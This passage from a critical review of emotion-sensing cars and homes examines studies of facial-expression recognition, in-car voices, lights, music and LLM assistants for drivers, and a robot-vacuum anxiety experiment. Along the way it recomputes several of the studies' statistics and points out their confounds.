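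*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) supports the other side of the dispute. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues at Google used one program to classify facial expressions in six million public videos from 144 countries, and others to identify what was happening in each video. Sixteen kinds of expression had distinct associations with particular situations across 12 world regions. For example, expressions that people associate with awe were more common in videos of fireworks, and those they associate with triumph were more common in videos of sporting events. About 70% of the associations in each region were shared across regions. The pattern held in a second set of three million videos, where the programs identified the situation only from titles and descriptions, so the faces could not have influenced that step.

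This is strong evidence that people in many countries make similar faces in similar situations, but it doesn't show what they feel. Cowen accepted this in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, saying that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". People at weddings and fireworks displays also often know someone is filming them.

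For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos that ranged from funerals to practical jokes. Viewers chose from 34 emotions to describe their reactions and rated the intensity of each. The researchers then used the recorded faces to predict the average feelings viewers reported for each video. Predictions from one person's recording had a correlation of 0.26 with the actual averages in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged faces over many viewers, the correlations were 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, after a correction for sampling error.

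Averaging helps because individual reactions vary. A recording of one American captured only 14.5% of the variation in expression relevant to the prediction. The researchers' formula implies that the average of ten recordings would capture about 63% and the average of fifty about 89%. A film studio could therefore learn a great deal from the faces of fifty people watching a comedy, but a car can't average across people because it has only one driver.

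Even these results may overstate how well a car could read a driver's emotions. The researchers told viewers to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, because some people in a pilot study had held back. Drivers get no such instruction. The researchers also compared each face with other viewers' feelings about the same video, so the 0.26 does not measure how well a face reveals its owner's feelings.

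Context could make facial expressions more useful for reading emotion. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* suggests that spontaneous reactions in a real setting may be more informative than reactions in an abstract laboratory task. Barrett and colleagues recommend combining many weak signals from the same person across many situations. A car is well suited to this because it records the traffic and carries the same driver every day. But Karas and colleagues list context, personalisation and identifying which passenger is speaking among the technical challenges for emotion recognition in cars.

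### Voices, bodies and tests for cars

Researchers have not found a bodily pattern that reliably identifies any one emotion, though bodily signals may seem more objective than faces. According to Barrett and colleagues, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Individual studies often report patterns that separate one emotion from another, but later studies fail to find the same patterns, even with the same methods and similar participants.

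*Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, which reviews research on a computer tutor, compares several measures of students' emotions. Face-reading software agreed with the students' own reports 75.6% of the time when the researchers grouped similar emotions, such as anger and frustration. Agreement was 84% for happiness but 7% for surprise. Skin conductance agreed with the students' reports 41% of the time. Agreement was higher when students gave a feeling the top rating on a five-point scale. This is a problem for mood steering, because most feelings at home or on an ordinary commute are mild.

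Language models let a system combine voice with other information. *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Liu, Mengke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects a speech model and an image model to Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The system takes in the driver's speech and a picture of the road, then writes a safety reminder followed by a few supportive words. It identified the emotion correctly in 63.8% of test cases.

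The team took the speech from a collection of acted recordings and added noise, echo and other distortions to imitate a car. They then paired the clips with road photographs from another collection. A version of the system that used only the voice scored 62.5%, so the road pictures and the method of combining them added little. A version that used only the road pictures scored 59.1%, although the pictures contained no information about the speaker. The most likely explanation is that the pairing process linked certain kinds of road to certain emotions. If so, part of the score comes from the way the team assembled the data, and that part could disappear on a real road. Liu and colleagues present the data as a test of feasibility. The InCarEmo recordings do come from a car, but they also show scripted scenes.

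*Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, August 2026) examined reactions closer to those of everyday driving. The researchers put 30 people aged 18 to 84 in a simulated self-driving car, with word puzzles to solve on a tablet. The tablet regularly interrupted the puzzles with a task, such as asking the car to play a song or order food. The car sometimes responded wrongly, in ways designed to cause surprise, confusion or frustration. For example, it added an unexpected delivery fee, ordered the wrong food or repeatedly failed to place the order.

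People's ratings broadly matched the researchers' intentions, although frustration and confusion differed clearly only on the question about frustration. Software measured their face and head movements from video. On average, these movements differed between the car's correct and faulty behaviour, and between the three kinds of fault. Blinking and movements around the mouth were among the most informative signs.

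These differences suggest that a camera can detect some signs of mild annoyance, but they are group averages, and some people reacted only slightly or not at all. Ngo and colleagues didn't test whether software could identify one person's reaction. Parted lips were the most consistent sign separating faulty behaviour, correct behaviour and a baseline period in which participants sat still. However, some of the mouth movements may have come from talking, since people had to repeat themselves when an order kept failing. Movements involved in smiling also helped to separate the three kinds of fault. Software that treats every smile as pleasure would make mistakes because, as the researchers note, people sometimes smile when they are frustrated.

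The team analysed video from a camera at the steering wheel, because cameras at the mirror and on the windscreen pillar missed parts of people's faces. Karas and colleagues report that BMW mounted the cabin camera of its iX above the mirror, where it covers every seat. That position may be a poor one for reading the driver's emotions.

### Differences between groups of people

Cowen and colleagues found that a model trained on American faces worked less well on Japanese ones, and vice versa. They closed much of the gap by adjusting for how intense expressions usually were in each country, since the Japanese participants generally moved their faces less. A carmaker could make the same adjustment, though the Japanese survey had only 61 participants.

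The survey answers show a different problem for systems that describe feelings by valence and arousal. English-language and Japanese viewers gave closely matching reports of specific emotions, such as amusement and fear, across the videos, and their reports of valence had a correlation of 0.74. Their reports of arousal had a correlation of about −0.07, so a video that excited English-language viewers was no more likely than any other to excite Japanese viewers. A song or lighting scene that a designer tested for arousal in one country might have a different effect in another.

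Culture also affects how people label the training data. Barrett and colleagues describe research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Western researchers usually treat it as a sign of fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza of Tanzania matched faces to emotions in the supposedly universal way. The raters who labelled faces for the study of six million videos were all English speakers in India, so the recogniser learned their interpretations.

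Skin colour can also affect the output. Nazanin Andalibi, who studies information technology at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that some earlier algorithms associated Black faces with negative emotions no matter how much the person smiled. Cowen and Prasad report that Google's recogniser performed consistently across demographic groups for the 16 expressions it handled best. This is reassuring about some kinds of error, but the test labels were similar in kind to the training labels. If human raters see more anger in Black faces than is there, a program that copies their mistake can score equally well for every group.

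The available evidence on age and disability is about people's facial expressions rather than software errors. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* describes many studies that found no difference between older and younger adults' expressions, some that found weaker expressions in older people and some that found stronger ones. *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production* reports several patterns of expression among autistic adults. A single correction for everyone over 70, or for every autistic driver, would therefore probably be wrong for many of them. Comparing each person with their own baseline is better, but it corrects only for how much their face moves. The software would still need to learn what the movements mean for that person.

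### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that performs well in tests can still be wrong most of the time when it acts, because strong emotions are rare. In this invented example, a driver is angry in 5% of minutes. The detector catches 80% of the angry minutes and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 minutes of driving, this gives the following results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
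|---|---|---|---|
| Driver angry | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Driver not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are right. If the car plays calming music after every alarm, it will usually play it to someone who isn't angry. Yet the detector is correct in 895 of the 1,000 minutes, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 90%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be correct 95% of the time.

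Catching more of the anger would barely make the alarms more reliable. If the detector caught all 50 angry minutes, about 34% of its alarms would be right. If it caught only as many as the original detector but gave false alarms in 1% of the other minutes instead of 10%, 81% would be right. The car could also act only in situations where anger is more common. If drivers were angry in 20% of minutes in heavy traffic, two thirds of the original detector's alarms there would be right.

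How much a misreading matters depends on what the car does next. If it mistakes a calm driver for an angry one, offering her a song does little harm, but telling her that she sounds angry may make her angry.

### Learning what works without naming the emotion

A system can try to change emotions without identifying them. The Affective DJ chose songs by their effect on skin conductance alone, and a modern program could choose lights and phrases by whether they produced the response its designer wanted. European law might still class such a program as an emotion recognition system, depending on what it infers from people's bodies.

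A program designed to make people calmer still faces the difficulty of measuring emotion, because it needs some way to tell whether it has succeeded. If it is built to lower a driver's skin conductance, for example, it might end up blowing cold air, since people sweat less when they are cool. That would lower the reading without making the driver calmer.

False alarms can also make useless actions look effective. In the example above, the detector raises 95 alarms when the driver isn't angry. If its errors occur at random, about 85 of these will disappear in the next minute whatever the car does. A program that plays music after each alarm would count those as successes. To measure the music's effect, the program would have to do nothing after a random sample of alarms and compare the results.

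A comparison across enough drivers could work even with a poor detector, because random errors average out, as do the differences between individual faces. A carmaker might learn that a song calms people slightly on average without knowing whether it calmed a particular commuter.

A company that wants people to listen longer or buy more can count minutes and sales exactly, so its program can learn which songs increase them without estimating anyone's feelings. Poor emotion recognition is therefore a bigger obstacle to a car designed to comfort its driver than to one designed to sell her something.

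## Experiments on changing drivers' moods

Researchers can test a car's attempts to change a driver's mood without using software to detect that mood. They induce a known mood, for example with sad film clips, and then have the car respond as if it had detected it. Most experiments on drivers work roughly this way. They can show whether the response changes how drivers feel and drive, though a car on the road would have to recognise the mood first.

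### Matching the car's voice to the driver

Papers on emotion-sensing cars often cite a 2005 experiment by Clifford Nass, Ing-Marie Jonsson and colleagues at Stanford University and a Toyota research centre. The team seems to have published it twice, as *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (2005) and as a longer conference paper, *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005).

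The researchers showed 40 adults about five minutes of film and television clips. Half saw happy clips, and the rest saw sad or disturbing ones. Each person then played a PlayStation 2 driving game for about fifteen minutes, using a steering wheel and pedals. As they drove, a recorded woman's voice called Chris made 36 remarks, such as asking whether the lanes were a little too narrow. Everyone heard the same words, but half the people in each mood group heard them in an energetic, happy voice and the other half in a subdued, sad one.

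Drivers who heard a voice that matched their mood had fewer than half as many accidents as the others. They also talked to Chris more and rated themselves as more attentive. Jonsson and colleagues called the consequences of matching "enormous", but the statistical evidence for the drop in accidents is borderline. They report it as significant at the usual 5% level with a test value of 4.10, just short of the 4.11 needed for a sample of this size. To measure attention, the team asked drivers to honk whenever they heard a horn. Matched drivers tended to honk sooner, but the difference was not significant. The paper's discussion still credits them with "more attention to the road".

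The experiment had no neutral voice or silent drive for comparison, so it can't show whether a matching voice helps or a mismatched one does harm. Boing Boing's *A Morose and Downbeat Woman is My Co-Pilot* (2010), a first-person account of the research, makes it seem quite possible that a mismatched voice does harm. It reports that upset drivers had about twice as many accidents with the happy voice as with the depressed one, and that they preferred the subdued voice. The researchers measured how upset people were before the drive but report no such measure afterwards, so their experiment provides evidence about moods and driving but no evidence that a car's voice can change a mood.

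Later papers disagree about what the experiment found. In *Detecting and Influencing Driver Emotions using Psycho-physiological Sensors and Ambient Light*, Hassib, Braun and colleagues (2019) first write, correctly, that drivers had fewer accidents when the voice matched their emotion, but later write that a contrasting tone worked better. An engineer who relied on the second description would design a car whose voice contrasts with the driver's emotion, which went with more accidents. An engineer who used the Osaka formula from the first section with a mildly pleasant target mood might make the same mistake, because the car would probably predict that a cheerful voice brings a sad driver closest to the target.

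The experiment did not test angry drivers, and it isn't obvious that a car should respond to an angry driver in an angry voice. But according to the 2021 survey by Braun and colleagues, a study of 20 American drivers found that angry-sounding speech made them more alert. In 2025, Huang, Lv and Qiang ran a randomised trial that used a language model to match an assistant's spoken emotions to the driver's. Liu and colleagues report that matching also improved safety-related driving behaviour in that trial.

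### Putting a frustrating event in a better light

A voice can also talk about whatever has upset the driver. Harris and Nass tested this in *Emotion regulation for frustrating driving contexts* (2011). In a simulator, 36 American university students drove a course with long red lights and drivers who cut in. After each frustrating event, one group heard a remark that played it down, such as a suggestion that the other driver hadn't meant it. A second group heard remarks that drew attention to the bad behaviour, and a third drove in silence. The first group drove better and reported less negative emotion than either of the others.

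This experiment is more informative than the one with Chris because it included a silent group, and the kinder remarks did better than no voice. But the 36 people were split into three groups of about twelve, so a few unusually careful drivers could make a group look good.

*Emotion regulation for drivers* (Harris, 2011), a dissertation, describes a larger experiment in which 112 people were assigned to handle frustration either by reinterpreting what had happened or by suppressing their reaction. The type of regulation strongly affected drivers' attitudes but had only a minimal effect on how they drove. The experiment compared the two methods with each other, so both might still be better than nothing. It does suggest that drivers' attitudes toward a traffic jam can change considerably with little change in their driving.

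Harris's proposed system would also avoid the problem of reading emotions. It would detect a traffic jam or a car cutting in and assume the driver was frustrated. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, but the driver would then hear only one unnecessary remark.

This kind of prompt gives the driver a reason to calm down, which slow music doesn't. But the car usually has no way to check whether the reason is true, and some people do cut in on purpose. If the prompt always described cutting in as an accident, it would sometimes mislead the driver in order to calm her.

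Reinterpreting a situation may also change how dangerous the road seems. Anger makes people see less risk, and fear makes them see more. In laboratory studies of 299 Chinese drivers, cited in a survey by Braun and colleagues, reinterpretation brought angry and fearful drivers' perception of risk back towards normal. For the angry drivers, this would mean noticing more danger, which is probably more useful than feeling better.

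### Empathic speech against light and a face on the screen

Braun, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies*, compared several responses to drivers' anger and sadness. They analysed data from 60 BMW employees, who drove a stationary BMW in front of a curved screen. Half wrote down an experience that had made them very angry, and the other half wrote down one that had made them very sad. Before each response, the drivers told the story aloud to themselves for five minutes while driving, with the microphone off.

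Everyone then experienced four responses and a drive with none, in varying order:

- a strip of light along the dashboard, purple-blue for anger and green-yellow for sadness
- an angry or sad cartoon face filling the central screen
- a voice that said the driver seemed distracted and offered to turn on the radio
- an empathic voice that said it understood the driver's anger or sadness, sometimes felt the same way, and offered music.

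Drivers' ratings of their anger or sadness fell most after the empathic voice. They also found it more pleasant than having no response, and ranked it first by a small margin. The face came last, and the negative emotion fell less after it than when the car did nothing.

Braun and colleagues conclude that the empathic voice was the most effective at reducing negative emotions, but its advantage was not statistically significant in their own analysis. The responses did differ overall in how much the ratings fell. Ratings also fell in the drive with no response, since people calm down when they stop telling an upsetting story. Heart rate did not differ between the responses, and neither did facial expression among the angry drivers.

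It is also hard to know how much of the voice's appeal was empathy. Seventeen of the 60 people noticed no difference between the two voices. The plain one told people they were distracted, which is slightly insulting, so the other may have sounded kinder by comparison. A car also doesn't feel the way its driver does, so drivers who like being told that it sometimes does may like it less when they think about it.

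None of the responses improved driving, and the coloured light made it worse. Drivers wandered more within the lane with the light than with no response, and angry drivers wandered most, by 0.23 m. Braun and colleagues compare this with a published threshold of 0.25 m for unsafe driving.

### A light that ran on a timer

Hassib and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the BMW study, reported the opposite result for light. Their experiment comes nearest to the full idea of a car that senses emotion and responds. Twelve people, mostly engineers or students, sat in a stationary BMW i3 facing a projected motorway. They wore a headband that recorded brain activity and a chest strap that recorded heart rate. Each person watched a gloomy music video, then drove for six minutes on an easy road. They then did three stressful drives, each after another gloomy video, in which trucks came close and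 other cars made annoying manoeuvres. One of these drives had no added light, one had blue light around the dashboard and one had orange.

The researchers later trained software to estimate each driver's feelings from the brain signals. It scored 78.9% for valence and 68.7% for arousal, each divided into four levels. These scores probably overstate its accuracy. The researchers trained the software separately for each person on 2.5-second windows, but each person gave only 20 ratings of each kind per session, so many neighbouring windows had the same label. If the researchers split the windows randomly between training and testing, as is common, the software could score well by recognising which part of the session a window came from. One driver's valence ratings also all fell in the same level, so the software had nothing to distinguish.

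The light came on for 30 seconds at a time on a fixed schedule, whatever the driver was feeling. The paper presents the concept as a full loop of sensing and feedback, but in the experiment the software did not control the light.

The main result concerns the standard deviation of lane position, which measures how far a car typically strays from its average position in the lane. Over whole drives, it was between 0.47 and 0.49 m in every condition, with or without light. While the light was on, the deviation was 0.28 m for both colours. Hassib and colleagues conclude that the light helped drivers keep to their lane.

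If that is right, the light would have improved driving while it was on and worsened it while it was off, with no overall benefit. The light was on for a third to a half of each drive, depending on how one reads the schedule. For the whole-drive figure to be about 0.48 m, the figure for the unlit spells would have to be roughly 0.55 to 0.62 m, assuming the average position stayed the same. That is worse than the figure for the stressful drive with no light.

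The length of the measurements could explain at least part of the drop. Suppose a driver stays 0.4 m left of the lane's centre for half a minute, then 0.4 m right of it for the next half minute, and wanders by 0.28 m around each position. Measuring each half minute separately gives 0.28 m, while measuring the full minute gives √(0.28² + 0.4²) = 0.49 m. These results match both figures in the paper, even though the example involves no coloured light. Slow sideways shifts like these are plausible because the stressful drives included lane changes and a construction site with narrowed lanes.

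A check by Hassib and colleagues suggests this is not the whole explanation. They plotted the lit and unlit spells against the trend in the drive without light, and the cars wandered less when the light was on and more when it was off. But they give no figures for the unlit spells, and drivers also had a task that, like the light, ran on a timer. Every minute and a half, a beep signalled drivers to rate their feelings on a tablet to the right of the wheel. Reaching for the tablet could easily make a car wander, so if most beeps came in unlit spells, those spells would look worse even if the light had no effect. A fairer test would compare the same half minutes of the same road with and without the light.

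The effects on feelings were small. On a scale from 1 to 100, drivers rated valence at 53.4 with blue light, 52.0 with orange and 48.2 with none, and the difference between light and no light was significant. Arousal was slightly but not significantly higher with both colours, although a calming blue would be expected to lower it. Among the nine people whose chest straps worked, average heart rate was 1.6 beats a minute lower with blue light than with none.

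### Awareness or influence

A timer controlled the light, but in interviews several drivers said they had assumed it was reacting to their bodies or to the ratings they had given. Nobody had told them what it was for. One said he felt watched, although he knew that nobody was looking at his data. Others felt that the car was warning them or criticising their driving, mostly when the light was orange.

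Hassib and colleagues use these comments to distinguish two ways a light might work. It can make a driver aware that something is wrong and leave her to correct it, which is how several people interpreted the orange light. One man said it made him think about his mistakes and what he could do better. A light can also influence the driver's state directly, as the blue light was meant to do by relaxing her. Two people said blue made them feel relaxed but focused, though they weren't sure it had affected their driving. Four others noticed the lights but thought they had no effect on their mood or driving.

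The experiment can't show which of the two works better. The lane-keeping figures were identical for the two colours, which suggests that the colours mattered less than a light coming on, and two drivers said that any light made them concentrate. In their 2021 survey, Braun and colleagues also attribute the better driving to increased attention rather than a change in feeling.

A light that makes a driver aware of her stress is easier to defend against the charge of manipulation than one that calms her without her noticing, because it gives her information she can act on. But that information has to be true. Drivers in this experiment read an orange light as criticism, when only a timer controlled it. A light controlled by a poor emotion detector would often be no more informative.

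The survey also includes a simulator study of blue light, in which 30 British adults felt less angry and had lower systolic blood pressure with the light on. So light may well calm people in some circumstances and distract them in others. Braun and colleagues suggest that this depends on the light's brightness and position, and on how used to it the driver is.

### Music, breathing and cool air

Experiments on music, surveyed by Braun and colleagues, have given mixed results. In a simulator study of 17 French drivers, happy music made driving worse, while sad music led to calmer and better driving. In a study of 19 Dutch drivers, positive and negative music both calmed breathing compared with no music. In a series of American simulator studies with 132 students, those who listened to happy or sad music made fewer errors than those who drove without music.

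The same American researchers also let angry drivers choose their own music. These drivers reacted faster than angry drivers without music, but they drove more aggressively. Music had no significant effect on how the drivers said they felt. An angry person may well choose angry music, which is one of the better arguments for a car that suggests something calmer. It is also a reason to doubt that a system is safe just because the person chooses.

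Breathing exercises work more directly on the body. In a simulator with 24 American drivers, spoken or vibrating prompts to breathe slowly lowered their breathing rate without making their driving less safe. The drivers found the vibrations less distracting and more natural to follow than the voice. Two further studies, with 48 drivers in total, supported using slow breathing to calm drivers and fast breathing to wake them up. The exercises work only if the driver takes part, so nobody can use them on her without her knowledge.

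Some of the clearest results are for cool air. In simulator experiments, 67 German drivers were less tired and more alert with cool air streams than without them. They also drove better and preferred having the air. The results may be clearer partly because sleepiness is a simpler problem than anger, and partly because drivers who feel a cold draught on their faces know what the car is doing.

### Assistants that hold a conversation

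The older experiments used recorded voices. In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) gave 40 drivers an assistant that could reply to them. Each person made three drives of about fifteen minutes in a simulator that moved with the simulated car, once with no assistant, once with a scripted one and once with CARA, an assistant that ran on GPT-4. Every drive included four unpleasant surprises, such as a child running into the road or a driver behind them honking aggressively.

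After each surprise, both assistants said the same sympathetic lines. A human operator played them, so neither assistant had to detect how the driver felt. Unlike the other assistant, CARA let drivers talk to it at any time, about anything. They asked it about the traffic and requested jokes, and one asked whether it ever wished it could leave the car.

People drove more steadily with CARA. Their lane deviation averaged 0.21, compared with 0.25 with either the scripted assistant or no assistant, and their acceleration varied less. Bond and colleagues calculated 21 driving measures and found significant overall differences in four. Chance alone would produce about one, but three of the four were significant at the 0.1% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

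Mood probably does not explain the better lane keeping either. Negative feelings were almost identical in all three conditions, at 19.6, 19.7 and 19.6. Positive feelings were somewhat higher with CARA, but the differences from the other two conditions were not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The scripted assistant offered the same sympathy as CARA but did not improve lane keeping, so the conversation with CARA probably steadied the drivers. Talking may have kept them alert. Bond and colleagues cite earlier research in which a verbal task improved lane keeping among people tired from driving for well over an hour.

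Of 39 people, 25 liked CARA best, 12 preferred no assistant and only two preferred the scripted assistant's recorded sympathy. CARA was the favourite even though it failed to deal adequately with about 35% of requests. Nobody in the group had used ChatGPT's voice feature while driving before, so novelty could explain some of the enthusiasm.

Drivers asked CARA whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead and whether they should go around some people, although it could not see the road. A confident wrong answer to such a question would be far more dangerous than a badly chosen song.

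The August 2026 system by Liu and colleagues does have a view of the road, and it always responds to the road before the driver's feelings. In one example, the driver sounds sad and it is snowing. The system first tells her that the vehicle ahead is close and that she should brake gently, then adds that the snow may feel heavier today and that it is all right to feel that way. This order seems sensible, since a warning that comes a few seconds late is perhaps more harmful than a delay in comforting the driver.

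However, the team did not test the system with drivers. They judged its messages mainly by how well they identified the emotion and the hazards. A tenth of the score depended on how closely the wording resembled reference messages, which the team had built from templates. None of these criteria measured whether the messages calmed anyone. The system took about a quarter of a second per message on a powerful data-centre processor, and Liu and colleagues say it would have to become smaller to run in a car.

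### When help distracts or irritates

Anything that changes a driver's mood also takes some of the attention she may need for the road. In the BMW experiment by Braun and colleagues, a third of the drivers found the coloured light disturbing, and 26 of the 60 found the cartoon face disturbing or stressful. Fewer drivers complained that the voices distracted them, eight about the plain voice and nine about the empathic one. Drivers also objected to what they felt was paternalism, most of all from the face.

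People did not prefer the light, although the researchers had expected them to because it was less patronising than a voice. People seemed at least as happy with a car that openly offered them music, which is a small piece of evidence that mood steering doesn't have to be discreet to be acceptable.

Friendliness has drawbacks too. *Strong interactions with voice-guided vehicles do not result in safer driving* (2016) describes a study in which Ratan, Sah and colleagues found that giving a car a more personal voice led to more accidents. But *Driving with voices* reports a simulator experiment with 84 people in which a stiff, formal style of speech, combined with a higher pitch, caused more stress and mental effort.

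Timing probably matters as much as tone. Bond and colleagues mention research in which drivers made fewer errors when talking to a passenger than on a hands-free phone, because passengers could see when the traffic became difficult and paused or changed the subject. CARA could not do this, but it waited for drivers to speak first, except for its short introduction and its remarks after each surprise, so they could choose a quiet stretch of road. Jonsson and colleagues add that a voice should not follow every change in the driver's mood. A voice that did would be tiring and would soon seem unstable.

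An intervention that helps one driver can annoy another. Braun and colleagues describe a study in which 55 Americans drove on real roads and received warnings of congestion ahead, meant to prevent anger. Drivers prone to anger drove less aggressively, but the others drove more aggressively, and an average over all 55 could have hidden both effects. The warning may have given the second group an early reason to be annoyed.

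### Feelings, driving and crashes

Carmakers usually justify changing a driver's mood on safety grounds. This justification holds only if the car improves the driver's mood and the better mood improves her driving. In the experiments, mood and driving don't always improve together.

| Study | Drivers | Effect on feelings | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonsson and colleagues | 40 | Not measured after the drive | Fewer accidents with a matching voice |
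| Harris and Nass | 36 | Less negative when the voice played events down | Better |
| Harris | 112 | Strong effect on attitudes | Minimal |
| Braun and colleagues (2019) | 60 | Best with the empathic voice, but not clearly | Worse with light, otherwise unchanged |
| Hassib and colleagues | 12 | Slightly more pleasant with light | Unchanged over whole drives |
| Bond and colleagues | 40 | Negative feelings unchanged | Steadier with CARA |

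Only Harris and Nass found a clear improvement in both mood and driving, and their study was one of the smaller ones. In the other studies, drivers mostly felt different without driving better, or drove better without any sign that their mood was the reason. A carmaker that wants steadier driving might do better to work on alertness directly.

Lane keeping may also be the wrong thing to measure. Braun and colleagues describe an analysis of recordings from everyday driving in which angry drivers controlled their cars about as well as calm ones but drove more aggressively. If anger is dangerous because of what drivers choose to do, such as tailgating, measuring lane keeping will largely miss the danger. Many of the simulator tasks left little room for such choices because participants were told to follow the car in front.

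Strong emotion seems to be dangerous for drivers. Safe-D's *Evaluating Emotion Regulation Techniques for Supporting Driving Safety and Performance* cites research that found driving with elevated emotions ten times as risky as driving in a calmer state. Calming everyone would not necessarily remove nine tenths of that risk, because people who are often furious at the wheel may also drive badly when calm, and some of the emotion may come from dangerous situations that had already begun.

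Counting real crashes would show whether mood systems prevent them, but crashes are too rare for experiments of this size. Suppose drivers have one crash every twenty years on average and a mood system prevents a fifth of them. In a year, one would expect about 40 crashes among 1,000 drivers with the system and 50 among 1,000 without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 7,000 drivers in each group for a year. A large carmaker could run such a trial by switching the system on in randomly chosen cars. Because a university with a simulator can't run a trial that large, researchers count simulated accidents and measure lane position instead.

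The survey by Braun and colleagues includes a few studies on real roads besides the one on congestion warnings. Calming music put 22 Israeli students in a better mood, and a virtual-reality underwater scene relaxed 15 passengers. The students' response to the music weakened slightly with repetition, so short experiments may not show how people would respond over the long term. Hassib and colleagues studied each driver for about an hour, and Bond and colleagues for about two. A commuter who heard the same calming playlist twice a day for years might learn to relax at the first few notes, or might come to associate them with being stuck in traffic.

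## Experiments on changing mood in the home

Experiments on emotion-sensing homes don't involve driving, so they can concentrate on whether people feel better, but few have done this well. Some measured brain signals or skin temperature instead of mood, and others tested only whether the machine recognised it. The most direct test is the Osaka study by Yamauchi and colleagues, who used a robot vacuum to make people anxious and then tried to reassure them.

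### The robot vacuum and the shelf

The researchers furnished a classroom as a living room and had 40 people aged 18 to 29 sort receipts at a desk while the vacuum drove around, bumping into furniture. About twelve minutes into the main version of the session, it pushed over a shelf, which the researchers had positioned so that it couldn't hit anyone. After two more rounds of receipts, 15 people watched a five-minute video about a new system that used a camera to keep the vacuum away from obstacles. After the video, their vacuum avoided the shelves. Ten others, the control group, watched an advertisement for a household appliance, and their vacuum kept bumping into things. The remaining 15 got the same reassurance as the first 15, but in a longer session.

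Everyone repeatedly answered the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory's 20 questions about present anxiety, which give a score from 20 to 80. The falling shelf raised scores by 7 to 10 points on average. After the video, the main group's scores fell by 6.3 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differed) of 9.6. After the advertisement, the control group's scores fell by 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

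Yamauchi and colleagues tested each group separately. The fall was statistically significant in the main group but not in the control group, and they took this as a strong sign that the avoidance system had done more than natural recovery. But the two tests don't show whether the groups differed from each other. A group of ten is also less likely than a group of 15 to produce a significant result, even if both improve equally. A direct comparison gives:

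difference = 6.3 − 3.3 = 3.0

standard error = √(9.6²/15 + 7.8²/10) ≈ 3.5

The difference is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly how far such a difference would typically fall from the true one by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in favour of the advertisement to about 10 in favour of the avoidance system, so the experiment does not show an effect.

The Osaka result doesn't rule out a useful effect either. *Music as a non-pharmacological intervention for anxiety during extracorporeal shock wave lithotripsy* pooled eight studies of patients who heard music while shock waves broke up their kidney stones. Music lowered scores on the same anxiety inventory by about 4.5 points compared with the control condition, although the results varied greatly between studies. A true difference of 3 points would therefore be worth detecting. The Osaka team would have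 needed about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The longer session gives little further support, since scores fell by 3.7 points after the video, barely more than in the control group. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that early reassurance works better, but people in the longer session also had more time to calm down before the video. The median fall was 4.0 points in the longer session and 3.0 in the main group, so a few people with very large falls probably raised the main group's average.

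Another problem is that people filled in the questionnaire straight after the video, before the vacuum had run again, so nobody had yet seen it avoid anything. Any reassurance came from what the video told them, which was untrue because an experimenter was about to steer the vacuum by hand. The researchers explained this afterwards. A company might get the same fall in anxiety by announcing a repair it had not made, though the effect might last only until the next collision.

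Yamauchi and colleagues also suggest adapting such systems to personality, because women who rated themselves as emotionally stable seemed to get more relief. That correlation was the only one of 48 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and about two would be expected to do so by chance.

### Removing the cause of a feeling

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence that emotion-sensing homes work, because no sensor estimated anyone's feelings and everyone in a group got the same treatment however anxious they were. It would mainly have suggested that people relax when they expect a machine to stop knocking things over.

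An avoidance system removes the cause of the anxiety by keeping the vacuum from ramming the shelves. Dimmed lights and slow music would not have stopped the collisions, and if they had calmed people, those people might have left a hazardous machine running when they should have switched it off. The Osaka group's rule for choosing actions does not distinguish between fixing a problem and soothing the person it upsets, because it ranks actions only by the feeling they should produce. If the system predicted that music would bring a resident closer to calm than a repair would, it would choose the music.

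An experiment could give one group a repaired vacuum, another group slow music and a third group neither. Besides measuring anxiety, the researchers could record how many people switched the vacuum off. If the music made people calmer but also less likely to switch the vacuum off, it would have done them a disservice.

Appliances cannot remove many causes of distress at home, such as a bereavement or the noise of a neighbour's drill. In these cases, a home may only be able to soothe its occupants.

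### A sofa that chooses music

*A Music Interaction System Based on the Emotional Recognition of Older Adults* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "wellness sofa" for people over 60. A camera would read the sitter's face and posture, and the sofa would adjust its backrest and choose music to suit.

The experiment tested something much simpler. The researchers recruited 68 healthy people aged 60 to 75 from various parts of China. Each sat in a comfortable chair and listened to white noise and four clips of music: one pleasant and lively, one unpleasant and agitated, one sad and slow, and one pleasant and calm. Sixteen electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and the session took 15 to 20 minutes.

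Zhou and colleagues analysed the strength of brain waves at different frequencies and the changes in voltage during the first fraction of a second after a clip began. Both differed between the clips. This is good evidence that older people's brains respond differently to different sounds, but not that anyone's mood improved. The researchers report no mood ratings, and a voltage change 0.3 seconds after the first note can't be used to predict how someone will feel at the end of the song. Because each type of music had only one clip, the differences might come from a sudden opening or a particular instrument rather than from the emotion the clip was meant to express.

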